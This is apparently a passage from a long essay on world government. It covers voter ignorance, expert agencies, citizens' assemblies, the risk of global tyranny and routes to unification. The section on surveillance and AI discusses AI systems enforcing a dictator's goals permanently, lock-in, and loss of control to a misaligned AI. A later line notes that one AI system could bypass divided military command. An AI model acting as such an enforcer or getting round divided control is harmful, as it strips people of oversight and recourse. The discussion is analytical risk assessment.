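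Misleading evidence has a similar effect. Suppose the news supports the right answer on four questions out of five, and each voter is right 60 per cent of the time on those questions. On the fifth, the news is misleading and each voter is right 40 per cent of the time. A single voter is then right 56 per cent of the time overall, while the majority of a thousand or more voters is right about 80 per cent of the time. Adding a billion voters would make almost no difference, because they would be misled on the same questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the more modest conclusion that larger groups tend to do better but do not approach certainty.

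A world electorate could have an advantage because people in different countries read different news and often favour their own side, so some of their errors would cancel out. Americans and Indians, for example, might each exaggerate how much the other should cut emissions. Errors that nearly everyone shares, such as neglecting a danger because it has never happened, would remain. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions without a right answer, and many of the hardest disputes in a world federation would be about who should pay.

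### Independent agencies

If voters are badly informed, they could delegate some decisions to people who know more. In *10% Less Democracy* (2020), the economist Garett Jones argues that rich democracies would govern better if voters had slightly less influence, for example through longer terms of office and more independent agencies. Jones would keep elections, and accepts that democracies are much better than dictatorships at avoiding famine and mass killing.

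The best-known evidence concerns central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation between 1955 and 1988, without slower growth or higher unemployment. Adam Posen objected that countries with a strong financial industry tend to have both low inflation and independent central banks, so independence may explain less of the low inflation than it seems to.

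The evidence on term length is more direct. Paola Conconi, Giovanni Facchini and Maurizio Zanardi (2014) found that American senators, who serve six years, were more likely to vote for freer trade than members of the House, who serve two. But in the last two years of their terms, senators voted much like House members, apparently because the same senators became more protectionist as an election approached.

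A world agency for DNA printers could work like a central bank. An elected legislature would decide how much risk to accept, and specialists on long, fixed terms would decide which machines met the standard. But the agency's performance would be harder to judge than a central bank's, which anyone can check against monthly inflation figures. There might be no engineered pandemic for 30 years and then one, and nobody could tell beforehand whether the agency had been careful or lucky.

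Specialists also have their own interests. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974. Virologists are best able to judge dangerous virus research, but some of them would lose their grants under strict limits. Caplan's survey suggests that self-interest does little to distort what economists believe, but it did not test how experts behave once they have power.

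Even honest and competent experts would need consent. As the philosopher David Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In a country, the usual answer is that elected legislators gave the agency its powers and can take them back. That answer would be weaker in a world federation if nearly every member had to agree before the agency's powers could be changed. Many of the experts would also come from a few rich countries, and poorer members might see the agency much as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's atomic authority.

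### Citizens chosen by lottery

A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people a reason to learn about an issue, because each member has one vote in about a hundred instead of one in millions. Organisers choose the members by lottery, adjust the group to resemble the population, and pay them to hear evidence and discuss it before they vote. By Condorcet's formula, 101 people who are each right 60 per cent of the time reach a correct majority 98 per cent of the time, while a billion people who are each right 49 per cent of the time almost certainly reach a wrong one. But the formula assumes that people's errors are independent, and those of assembly members are not, because they all hear the same briefings. Whoever chooses the witnesses also has great influence.

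Ireland has the most successful record with citizens' assemblies. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair voted by 64 per cent to allow abortion for any reason. In a 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The similar results don't show that either vote was correct, but the assembly helped politicians face a question they had avoided for decades.

France's citizens' assembly on climate change is a closer parallel. In 2020 its 150 members agreed on 149 proposals, many of them demanding. This suggests that ordinary people will make sacrifices for the future after studying the subject. President Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them. The members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

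The Global Assembly of 2021 was a worldwide citizens' assembly. Its organisers drew 100 places by lottery, weighted towards densely populated areas, and local groups found candidates near each one. A second lottery chose 100 people from these candidates. They met online with interpreters for 68 hours and presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow. The assembly showed that people from very different countries, some of whom could not read, could discuss a global problem and agree on a text. But no government had promised to act on the declaration, and it had no visible effect on the negotiations.

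Porter and Gibbons think randomly chosen chambers would do more to counter ignorance and irrationality than the other reforms they consider. But they object that such chambers would have mainly advisory powers, and that a chamber that screened out the least informed candidates might do even better. If an assembly had real power, its small size would be a weakness, because a government or company could bribe or threaten 51 people far more easily than half the world's voters. Autocrats could also threaten the families of members from their countries. A secret ballot and a new lottery for each question would help. Until somebody has tried those protections under pressure, assemblies seem safer as advisers whose proposals a legislature must answer in public.

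### Forecasters and guardians of the future

Governments could also rely more on people with a proven record of predicting events. In a tournament funded by American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked thousands of volunteers for probabilities on questions about world politics, and scored their accuracy. The best 2 per cent kept their lead from year to year, so luck was not the main reason for it. Training and teamwork also improved accuracy.

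Most of those questions resolved within about a year, and evidence on longer-range forecasts is scarcer and more mixed. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts of up to 25 years that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. A world authority could use forecasters to warn it of a failing treaty or a likely outbreak, but it could not check their record on human extinction, because no one would survive to score a correct forecast. Voters or legislators would still have to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk.

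Other proposals try to represent people who are not yet born. In *The Long View* (Cargill and John 2021), Tyler John and William MacAskill propose government research bodies with long time horizons, compulsory assessments of how laws affect posterity, citizens' assemblies on the future, and a legislative chamber for future generations. Nobody has tried such a chamber, but a few countries have had an official who represents future generations.

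Wales created the best-known office, the Future Generations Commissioner, under a 2015 law. The commissioner reviews how public bodies consider the long term and makes recommendations. A body that rejects a recommendation must publish its reasons, but the commissioner cannot overrule it. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a planned motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, after the commissioner campaigned against it. The First Minister cited both the cost and the environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much the commissioner influenced the decision. The office has probably affected how Welsh officials discuss policy more than the policies they adopt.

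Stronger offices have not lasted. In 2001 Israel set up a commission that could demand information from ministries and time to comment on bills, which in practice let it delay legislation. Legislators disliked the interference, left the commissioner's post empty from 2006 and later abolished it. Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, who began work in 2008, could investigate complaints and challenge government projects, but in 2012 a new law reduced the ombudsman to a deputy with weaker powers. A world federation could protect such an office in its constitution, but that would make the office harder to correct if it used its powers badly. Porter and Gibbons add that caring more about the future does not make people better informed about it, so an ignorant electorate might make different mistakes instead.

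### How autocracies do on the same tasks

On average, democracies seem to handle disasters better than dictatorships. Matthew Kahn (2005) compared deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 and found that democracies suffered fewer. Democracies also tend to be richer and less corrupt, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of democracy from those of wealth and good government. Dictators do not have to wait for voters to understand a problem, and some have prepared for disasters very well. In 2004, Cuba moved nearly two million people out of the path of Hurricane Ivan, and nobody there died.

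Ignorance is also a serious problem in autocracies, where the ruler is more often the one who lacks information. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials were afraid to report poor harvests and claimed enormous ones. The government took grain based on those claims, and tens of millions of people starved. The economist Amartya Sen has observed that no famine of that kind has occurred in a working democracy with a free press. Even if voters know little about farming, journalists can report that people are starving, and the opposition can use those reports against the government.

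Long time horizons do not guarantee good decisions either. China's leaders kept the one-child policy from about 1980 until 2015, more than 20 years after the birth rate had fallen below the level needed to keep the population stable. An elected government might never have adopted the policy, and would have found it much harder to keep. Many autocrats also have short horizons, because a ruler who fears a coup next year may care little about a flood in ten years.

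Democracies are therefore better at correcting failures that voters can see than at preventing those they can't, and autocracies do not reliably do better at either. This may be tolerable for climate change, since voters can see the damage growing and change course, but it is much less tolerable for a catastrophe that happens only once.

Porter and Gibbons do not dispute that today's democracies outperform today's autocracies. They suggest that free speech and the rule of law may explain this, rather than equal votes, so a state that kept those liberties but gave some people more political power might do better than either. The closest example may be Hong Kong in the last decades of British rule, which had a free press and independent courts although its people could not choose their government. Those liberties depended on a democratic parliament in London, and they shrank after China took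 control. A world government would have no outside parliament to protect its people's liberties.

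## The risk of a global tyranny or a permanent mistake

The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in less than four years. The killing ended when Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978 and took the capital within two weeks. If a world government behaved as the Khmer Rouge did, no neighbour could invade to stop it, and its victims could not escape to another country.

People under a world government would have no better-governed country to compare it with. For decades, most East Germans could watch West German television and see that people lived better there. After Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans left by that route, and their government lost power within months.

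### Kant's warning and the loss of exit

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that if one state outgrew its rivals and absorbed them into a universal monarchy, the result would be worse than leaving the states separate, even though he regarded their relations as a state of war. He thought such a despotism would be too large to govern well and would crush whatever was good in people before it collapsed. Differences of language and religion keep peoples from merging, and Kant expected lively competition between them to produce a better peace than a despotism that weakened them all.

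This prediction is somewhat reassuring, because a tyranny that collapses is not permanent. But Kant wrote when orders travelled by horse and sailing ship. China's government now rules about 1.4 billion people, more than lived on earth in 1795, and shows no sign of losing control because of distance.

In his essay for the Cato Institute, Somin puts more weight on emigration, or "voting with your feet". Unlike a voter, a person who moves abroad is certain to get a different government, so they have good reason to find out which is better. Governments also compete for workers and investment, which limits how badly they can treat people. A world government would face no such competition and could not learn from another country's success.

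Emigration is already impossible for many of the people who need it most. War and persecution had displaced about 123 million people by the end of 2024, according to the UN refugee agency, and roughly 60 per cent remained in their own countries. Somin concedes that a world government might open borders between its regions. That would help people escape a bad regional government but not a bad central one.

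A small yearly risk of tyranny adds up over time, as the risk of nuclear war does. A democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a century. Somin gives 37 per cent, but that is the chance that it stays democratic. He thinks the yearly risk could be higher, since most of the world's people have little or no experience of stable democracy. The worst case would be a totalitarian government, which tries to control nearly all of life, not just politics. Somin guesses that even under a world government, the chance of this within a century or two would be far below 50 per cent.

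### How totalitarian regimes have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan has examined why totalitarian regimes end. In an outline of his argument for Econlib (2005), he notes that the main ones did not last very long. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the rest of the world was lucky.

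Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders is as committed as the one before. While freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or it will fall dangerously behind, but those leaders may then stop believing in their own system. Caplan thinks this kind of half-heartedness ended the Soviet Union. He wrote of Gorbachev's generation, in a post for Econlib (2010), that "they just weren't evil enough to retain power". A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so its future leaders might never learn about an alternative.

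North Korea is a difficult case for this argument. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice and has ruled for 78 years beside a much richer and freer South Korea. So rivals do not always bring down a totalitarian regime, and a ruthless family can solve the succession problem without new technology. Both points make a world tyranny more worrying, because it could copy the Kims' methods and would have no border to guard.

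In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He also described how certain conditions would change his estimate.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
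| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents control it | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

The two estimates about screening reflect a fear that a government could select for obedience. Caplan expects children to be healthier and smarter but still varied if parents do the choosing. In *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, published on Bet On It, he writes that the population might become docile enough to make totalitarianism stable if governments had complete control.

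Unifying the world matters far more in these estimates, multiplying the risk by 250. If the only possibilities were one country or at least as many as today, the figures would imply that Caplan put the chance of all countries merging at about one in five. He admits that the estimates involve guesswork. In a post for Econlib (2008), he warned that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes might become the excuse for a world government, but added that he had never lost sleep over it. Ten years later, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he saw hardly any movement towards the danger, because the United Nations could do little without its members' cooperation.

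### What surveillance and AI could change

According to 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* (2024), totalitarian regimes have fallen in the past because of outside rivals, resistance at home and failures of succession. A world government would have no outside rivals, and AI could help it suppress resistance and manage succession.

Dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days. Armed drones would have carried out the order. Surveillance also takes many people. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of some 16 million. A world government with the same ratio would need about 45 million, any of whom might leak information or change sides. Software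 that monitored conversations could replace most of them. The wearable cameras and microphones that Bostrom imagined for catching bomb-makers would work just as well for catching people planning a strike.

Instead of naming a human successor, a dictator could leave an AI system in charge of the army and the police, with instructions to pursue the same goals for ever. Human successors change their minds, but engineers could keep many copies of a program and repair any that differed from the rest. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) examine whether advanced AI could preserve a set of goals and carry them out over very long periods. They include ageing and death among the past causes of instability, and neither would affect a program.

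However, the dictator would have to get the AI's goals right the first time. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced AI system will do what its owner intends for a year, let alone for a thousand. A dictator who made a mistake might lose control of the world to a machine with different goals, which could be just as bad for everyone else. New technology may also help people organise against a regime.

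80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 per cent, but is very unsure of the figure. It assumes that a dictator who had the technology and tried to rule for ever would have only a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, partly because the rest of the world would resist. A dictator who captured a world government would face no other countries that could resist, so the 5 per cent estimate is probably too low for that case.

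### One mistake made everywhere

A world government could also do lasting harm even if its leaders were honest and meant well. From the late 1950s, dozens of countries, including West Germany and Britain, allowed the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept asking for better evidence and never approved it. A world drug regulator run by Kelsey would have protected everybody, but one run by her British or German counterparts would have exposed American children as well.

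Suppose ten countries each have an independent 10 per cent chance of making a serious mistake. If a mistake harms only the country that makes it, separate decisions are safer, because the chance that all ten countries make it is one in ten billion, compared with 10 per cent if one government decides for all of them. But if one country's mistake can harm everyone, as with an escaped virus, a single government is safer, because the chance that at least one of ten separate governments makes the mistake is 65 per cent.

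The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a world government could preserve itself even if it was harmful, because it would have no outside threats. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he fears that over very long periods such a government might rot, commit "civilizational suicide", or stop people from settling other planets. It might well want to stop them, since distant colonies would be hard to control and could become rivals.

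Another post on Overcoming Bias explains the worry about suicide with an analogy. If your mood changes every month, and you die in any month when it turns suicidal, you need a thousand safe months in a row to live 83 years. For a 50 per cent chance of that, the risk in any one month must be below 0.07 per cent. Readers objected that a government's mood has to last for years before it changes policy, and that no suicidal cult has come close to taking over a country. One reader supposed that a world government had the same yearly risk of suicide as a person, about 13 in 100,000. It would then have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a century but only a 26 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years. There is no reason to think governments share the human rate, but the calculation shows how a small yearly risk adds up for any institution that is supposed to last for ever.

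Hanson also gives a reason to expect a world government to fail before it does permanent harm. People tend to feel loyal to their nation when outsiders threaten it, and a world government would have no outsiders. He expects the first attempt to promise too much, make people visibly worse off, and end with many of them vowing never to try again.

A more competent world government would be more dangerous if it had the wrong goal. Hanson has long promoted "futarchy", a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. He now fears that a world futarchy told to preserve itself and keep its residents content might do both very well, suppressing all rivals while its contented population shrank towards extinction.

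### Could a world government raise the risk of extinction?

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a global government would probably increase existential risk overall. It disputes Bostrom's suggestion that only worldwide monitoring could protect civilisation from certain inventions.

A world government charged with preventing existential risks would have to stay in power to do that job, and could come to see every opponent as a danger to humanity. The essay predicts that it would persecute dissenters and look for scapegoats. It would also suppress harmless inventions, because new industries create new elites who demand a share of power, as merchants did in feudal Europe. It would want the most dangerous technologies for itself, including nuclear weapons to deter rebels and an AI system that watched everyone. Abolishing borders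 would not make those weapons safe, since some of history's deadliest wars, such as the American Civil War, took place within one country.

The essay also points out that a government with the power to reduce a danger may lack the motive to do so. Most countries subsidise fossil fuels, for example, partly because of pressure from industries that would lobby a world government too.

As an alternative, the essay recommends faster technological progress, on the theory that every dangerous invention has an antidote. If an urn holds a deadly ball, its antidote and two harmless balls, and people draw one ball at a time, the deadly ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw two at a time, the deadly ball comes out before the antidote a third of the time and together with it another third.

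The weak point in this argument is its assumption that an antidote works as soon as it is invented. COVID-19 spread around the world within about three months, and the first vaccines reached the public about nine months after that. With a much deadlier virus, inventing the vaccine in the same year as the virus would not be soon enough. Some dangers may also have no antidote.

The argument against a surveillance state is stronger, but it applies to a narrower proposal than world government. A reader objected that Bostrom discusses the dangers of surveillance and does not present his plan as a cure for everything. The essay's author agreed that this was fair and that some of the wording was sloppy. The essay even supports international monitoring of nuclear weapons. A federation that inspected reactors and DNA printers would have far less reason to suppress new industries than a government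 that had to approve every invention.

### How much risk of tyranny would be worth accepting?

A rough calculation can put the two dangers side by side. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1/6 per century without a world government and 1/20 with one. The first figure is Ord's estimate for this century, which also covers irreversible collapse. The second is invented for illustration. If permanent tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction, a world government improves the odds as long as the risk of tyranny it adds is below

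1/6 − 1/20 = 7/60, or about 12 per cent per century.

If tyranny is w times as bad as extinction, the limit is 7/60 divided by w. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Extinction risk without a world government | Extinction risk with one | Highest acceptable risk of tyranny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 16.7% | 5% | 11.7% |
| It removes every danger except AI | 16.7% | 10% | 6.7% |
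| Both extinction risks are a tenth as high | 1.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Tyranny is half as bad as extinction | 16.7% | 5% | 23.3% |
| Tyranny is twice as bad as extinction | 16.7% | 5% | 5.8% |
| Separate states also run a 3% risk of permanent tyranny | 16.7% | 5% | 14.7% |
| A world government makes extinction more likely | 16.7% | 20% | None |

The second row uses Ord's estimate that AI alone poses a one in ten risk this century. Even if a world government eliminated nuclear war and engineered pandemics, it would still have to make AI much safer to reach the 5 per cent risk in the starting case. The last row represents the view in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, but the figure is invented. Anyone who accepts that view should reject a world government even if tyranny is impossible.

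Caplan's 25 per cent covers a thousand years, so it has to be converted to a risk per century before it can be compared with these limits. If a world government existed for all ten centuries, the risk would be about 2.8 per cent per century, well within the limit in the starting case. If countries merged only for the last two of those centuries, it would be about 13 per cent per century, just over that limit. Somin's example gives a 63 per cent chance of dictatorship per century, which would be acceptable in the starting case only if fewer than about one in five of those dictatorships became permanent.

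A world government therefore looks worthwhile on several of these estimates, but mainly because the starting case assumes that it would cut the risk of extinction by 70 per cent, a figure with less evidence behind it than almost any other in the calculation. If better vaccines and safer AI later brought the extinction risk among separate states down to 2 per cent, a world government with a tyranny risk above 2 per cent would no longer be worth keeping.

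### Which safeguards would weaken enforcement?

Limiting a world government to a short list of powers would only slightly weaken its enforcement against dangers on the list, but it would be hard to make the limits last. The American constitution lets the federal government regulate trade between states, and in 1942 the Supreme Court decided that this power covered a farmer who grew extra wheat to feed his own animals. Somin notes that such limits tend to give way in a crisis, and that an international body might grow into a world government without being called one. Very narrow wording would make the limits harder to stretch, but the government might then have no authority over a new danger until its members amended its constitution.

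In a federation, member governments can organise resistance to the central government. In the United States, for example, the federal government cannot order state police to enforce federal law. The same rule would make it harder for a world federation to round up dissidents, but also to search for illegal DNA printers if local police would not help. The federation could use its own inspectors for these searches if members had to admit them. A few thousand inspectors would be much less useful to a tyrant than command of every country's police.

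Dividing control of the armed forces would protect people most directly. Deudney would require several authorities to consent to any use of nuclear weapons, and a federation could divide control of its army in the same way. Suppose the army has five regional commands that decide independently, each with a 90 per cent chance of obeying a lawful order and a 20 per cent chance of obeying an unlawful one.

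| Commands that must agree | Lawful order succeeds | Unlawful order succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.7% |
| All 5 | 59% | 0.03% |

Requiring four of the five commands to agree prevents nearly all abuse and only slightly weakens enforcement, while requiring all five would give each command something like a Security Council veto. The commands would not be fully independent, since a popular tyrant might win over several at once. If all five used the same AI system to run their weapons, whoever controlled that system could bypass the vote.

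An expiry date, which MacAskill and Hadshar want for their coalition, would force members to reconsider the arrangement as dangers changed. But a country that wanted a forbidden weapon could prepare in secret and wait for the date. If members then failed to agree on a renewal, all the limits would lapse, as the limits on American and Russian warheads did when New START expired. Legislatures also tend to renew powers they have grown used to. In 2001 the US Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date would be even less useful against a tyrant, who could ignore it unless somebody else controlled part of the army.

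A right to secede would restore the exit that Somin fears losing, but it would do the most damage to enforcement. Any country that wanted a banned weapon could leave and build it, as North Korea did after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A federation could instead let members leave everything except the ban and its inspections. A country that seceded on those terms could not defeat the federation in a war, but it could take in refugees and show people elsewhere another way to live.

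## How a world government could come into being

Governments could negotiate the creation of a world government, or existing international institutions could slowly gain power over their members. One state could also come to dominate the rest, or whoever developed advanced AI first could gain a lead that nobody could overcome. The safeguards in a world government's constitution would depend largely on who wrote it.

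### Agreement among states

The thirteen American states formed a federal government by agreement in 1788, partly because they feared Britain and Spain. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that federations usually form when states face a military threat they cannot handle separately. A world federation would have no outside enemy, so a common danger such as nuclear war would have to take its place.

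The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues in *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism* (2019) that the problem that makes a world government necessary also stops states from creating one. Each state would like to free ride by keeping its army while the others disarm, so no government wants to go first. Tännsjö had earlier proposed that countries with safe borders put forces under the UN Security Council in return for guarantees, while an elected assembly gradually took over lawmaking. He now calls this plan "overly naïve", saying that it might work over many centuries but that global warming leaves too little time.

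A treaty can be written to take effect only after enough states have ratified it, so that no state risks joining alone. The American constitution, for example, took effect only after nine states had ratified it. A disarmament treaty could similarly require ratification by all nine nuclear states. No country would then have to disarm first, but each would still be tempted to hide a few warheads, and any of the nine could block the treaty by refusing to ratify it.

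A catastrophe might make governments more willing to form a world government. They founded the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second, but each war left a group of victors who could write the rules. COVID-19 killed millions of people and left no such group. The pandemic agreement that followed in 2025 explicitly denies the World Health Organization any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

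A negotiated world government would probably be open to correction, because suspicious founders would insist on limits to its power. It would probably have more trouble enforcing its rules, since the strongest states could demand exemptions as a condition of joining, as they did with the UN Security Council veto in 1945.

### Would the public support it?

Both supporters and opponents of world government have tended to assume that most people would reject it. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) tested this assumption on almost 42,000 people between 2018 and 2021. They lived in 17 countries that contain 54 per cent of the world's population (Argentina, Australia, Canada, China, Colombia, Egypt, France, Hungary, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia, South Korea, Spain, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States).

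Each person saw one randomly chosen version of the proposal. One version mentioned a world government without describing it. Another described it as democratic, with "free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation". A third gave it "the right and the power to deal with global issues" such as climate change, poverty and peace, and left everything else to national governments. A fourth combined the second and third descriptions.

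| Version | Support, each country counting equally | Support, weighted by population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Confined to global problems | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and confined to global problems | 69% | 72% |

A majority supported the combined version in every country except the United States, where 45 per cent did. Support was 56 per cent in Russia, about 71 per cent in China and at least 75 per cent in seven countries, including India, Egypt and Hungary. Support was generally higher in larger, poorer, weaker and less free countries, although 17 countries are too few to separate those influences reliably.

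Some of this support is shallow. The survey offered no neutral answer, and 28 of the 69 percentage points for the combined version came from people who only "somewhat" supported it. Almost a third of the Americans skipped the question, compared with 1 per cent or less in every other country except Britain, where the survey offered a "don't know" option. If the Americans who skipped it were spread evenly across the versions, about 31 per cent of Americans asked about the combined version said they supported it.

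The questions also left out taxes, foreign inspectors and the chance of being outvoted. Brutger and Clark found in *At What Cost?* that information about costs and American influence changed how Americans felt about international organisations, and that liberals and conservatives reacted differently. Support can also fall sharply when people vote on a specific text. In late 2004, about seven in ten French and Dutch people told pollsters they favoured a constitution for the European Union. The next year, 55 per cent of French voters and 62 per cent of Dutch voters rejected the proposed constitution.

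Ghassim and Pauli's results are good evidence against the claim that people everywhere dislike the idea of world government, but they do not show that people would accept a particular constitution. Public opinion also has little influence on foreign policy in countries like China and Russia. The only public that clearly objects is in the United States, where the Senate must approve any treaty by a two-thirds majority.

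### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, argues that a world state, meaning a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, will emerge whether or not anybody sets out to create one. Its members could keep their own cultures, economies and local politics. They could even keep their armies, as long as those armies enforced common decisions, but no member could go to war on its own.

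Military competition is one force pushing states toward a world government. States that fear each other compete to build better weapons, which makes wars more destructive and small separate states worse at protecting people. Nuclear one-worlders made a similar argument. Wendt does not think this is enough, because nuclear states can deter one another and may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty.

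Wendt therefore adds the philosopher Hegel's idea of a struggle for recognition. To recognise people is to accept that they have rights and that you must justify any violation of those rights. Wendt thinks people want recognition about as much as physical safety, since many risk their lives for it in wars and revolutions. People who are denied it tend to resist, and suppressing their resistance takes a lot of resources. Denying recognition does not satisfy the stronger side either, because respect means little to a master who can force a slave to show it.

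Wendt describes five stages, each of which solves a problem left by the one before.

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System of states | Nothing: any state may conquer another | Equal rivals exhaust each other, and conquered peoples rebel |
| Society of states | Each other's right to exist, but limited wars continue | Wars become costlier, and people do not want to die in them |
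| World society | Peaceful settlement of all disputes | No state has to help the victim of an aggressor |
| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any state can leave and rearm |
| World state | Rights that a common authority enforces | Wendt expects it to last |

States may skip stages or slip back. Wendt argues that if Germany and its allies had conquered the world in the 1940s, the conquered peoples would either have broken away and restarted the process or gained equal rights and completed it.

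The move from collective security to a world state is the hardest to explain, because collective security would already prevent most wars. Wendt argues that recognition is not secure if a state can withdraw it. If France promised to defend Kenya but kept the right to change its mind, Kenyans would depend on French goodwill. He concedes that great powers have the least reason to give up that right, but expects them to do so eventually, as destructive weapons spread and smaller countries and groups become more dangerous to them. North Korea, one of his examples in 2003, has since built nuclear weapons. The great powers have responded with sanctions and summits but have not offered to share their sovereignty.

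Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge in 100 to perhaps 200 years. A draft from January 2003 said within 100 years. As evidence of a long trend, he cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. Today there are about 200 states, so the number has halved about every 260 years. At that rate, going from 200 to one would take another 2,000 years.

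The number of states has also risen since 1945, when the UN had 51 members. Wendt thinks this supports his theory, because peoples need recognition of their own before they will willingly join something larger. But if mergers and break-ups both support the theory, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt neglects human choice while relying on it. Wendt helped to found constructivism, which holds that states' behaviour depends on shared ideas as well as military power, and is known for the claim that "anarchy is what states make of it". His original article allowed people's choices to affect how a world state forms and how quickly, but not whether it does. Shannon thinks that calling a world state inevitable distracts from the useful question of which conditions would make one possible.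 Wendt replied in the same issue of the journal. Other critics, drawing on Hegel, argue that a country whose own citizens feel free and respected may become more assertive abroad, in which case progress at home would not bring states together.

Shannon's objection is most serious for the last stage, where one great power could hold out for centuries. Humanity would also have to survive that long, and at the rate Ord estimates for this century, the chance of an existential catastrophe within 200 years would be 31 per cent. Wendt has identified a real pressure towards larger political units, but he has not shown that it must lead to a world state.

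### Trade, institutions and a forecast

If a world system of governance is likely to emerge at all, Jebari and Adler expect it to emerge within a few centuries rather than a few thousand years. Apart from Wendt, the theorists they discuss give no dates, so Jebari and Adler extrapolate from two trends and assume that liberal theories of international relations are right about where those trends lead. In these theories, trade makes war more expensive and creates demand for common rules and a way to settle disputes. The political scientist Robert Keohane adds that international institutions are hard to set up but easy to maintain, so governments tend to keep using them.

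The first trend is the growth of world trade, from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022. Most of that growth came before the financial crisis. By the World Bank's figures, the share was already about 61 per cent in 2008, and it fell to about 59 per cent in 2023. More trade would not necessarily lead to a common government. Singapore's trade is about three times its national income, yet it is still a sovereign state. Trade was also at a then-record share of output just before the First World War.

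The second trend is the growth of international institutions. Jebari and Adler's examples are the Helsinki Accords of 1975, the Law of the Sea, which took effect in 1994, and the International Criminal Court of 2002. More recent evidence is mixed. A treaty to protect wildlife on the high seas came into force in January 2026, but the United States left the World Health Organization that same month. None of the newer institutions can compel a great power to do anything. The recent record therefore gives little support to a forecast that a world government will form within a few centuries, although two decades of slow progress cannot refute it.

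The political scientist John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, thinks that institutions could never grow into a world government. As Jebari and Adler summarise his view, states without a central authority above them have to pursue power to survive. Strong states use institutions as tools of their own power, and weaker states will not peacefully submit to such institutions. Jebari and Adler do not argue the point themselves, but note that liberals dispute it.

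The history of the World Trade Organization suggests that international institutions can influence a strong state while it values the system as a whole, but cannot yet stop it from disabling them. In 2003 the organization's appeal judges ruled against American tariffs on steel, and President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs within weeks, when the European Union was about to retaliate. The United States later blocked the appointment of new judges, and since December 2019 there have been too few to hear any appeals.

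A world government that grew slowly would have time to find and correct its mistakes, and members could test each new power before granting another. The European Union grew this way, but its members still control their own armies. An adequate world government would eventually require the great powers to give up that control, which Mearsheimer says they will never do.

### Domination by one power

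A state might try to dominate the world because it feared a rival, or because it believed nobody else would deal with a common danger. Tännsjö thinks global warming makes it necessary to consider global despotism as a last resort.

Mearsheimer argues that a state can dominate its own region but not the whole world, because of what he calls the "stopping power of water". Sending an army across an ocean and keeping it supplied is so difficult that no state can conquer and control distant continents. Jebari and Adler reply that this obstacle is weakening. The British Empire came closest to global domination but could not impose its will on other major powers far from Europe. A future power would have nuclear-powered fleets, satellites and long-range drones, and could launch cyberattacks.

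These technologies make it easier to attack a distant country, but not much easier to govern one. The United States overthrew the Taliban government of Afghanistan within about two months in 2001, then spent twenty years and more than $2 trillion on a war that ended with the Taliban back in power. Nuclear weapons are now a bigger obstacle to conquest than water, because a would-be conqueror would have to disarm eight other nuclear states before any of them could fire back, and one surviving submarine could destroy dozens of cities.

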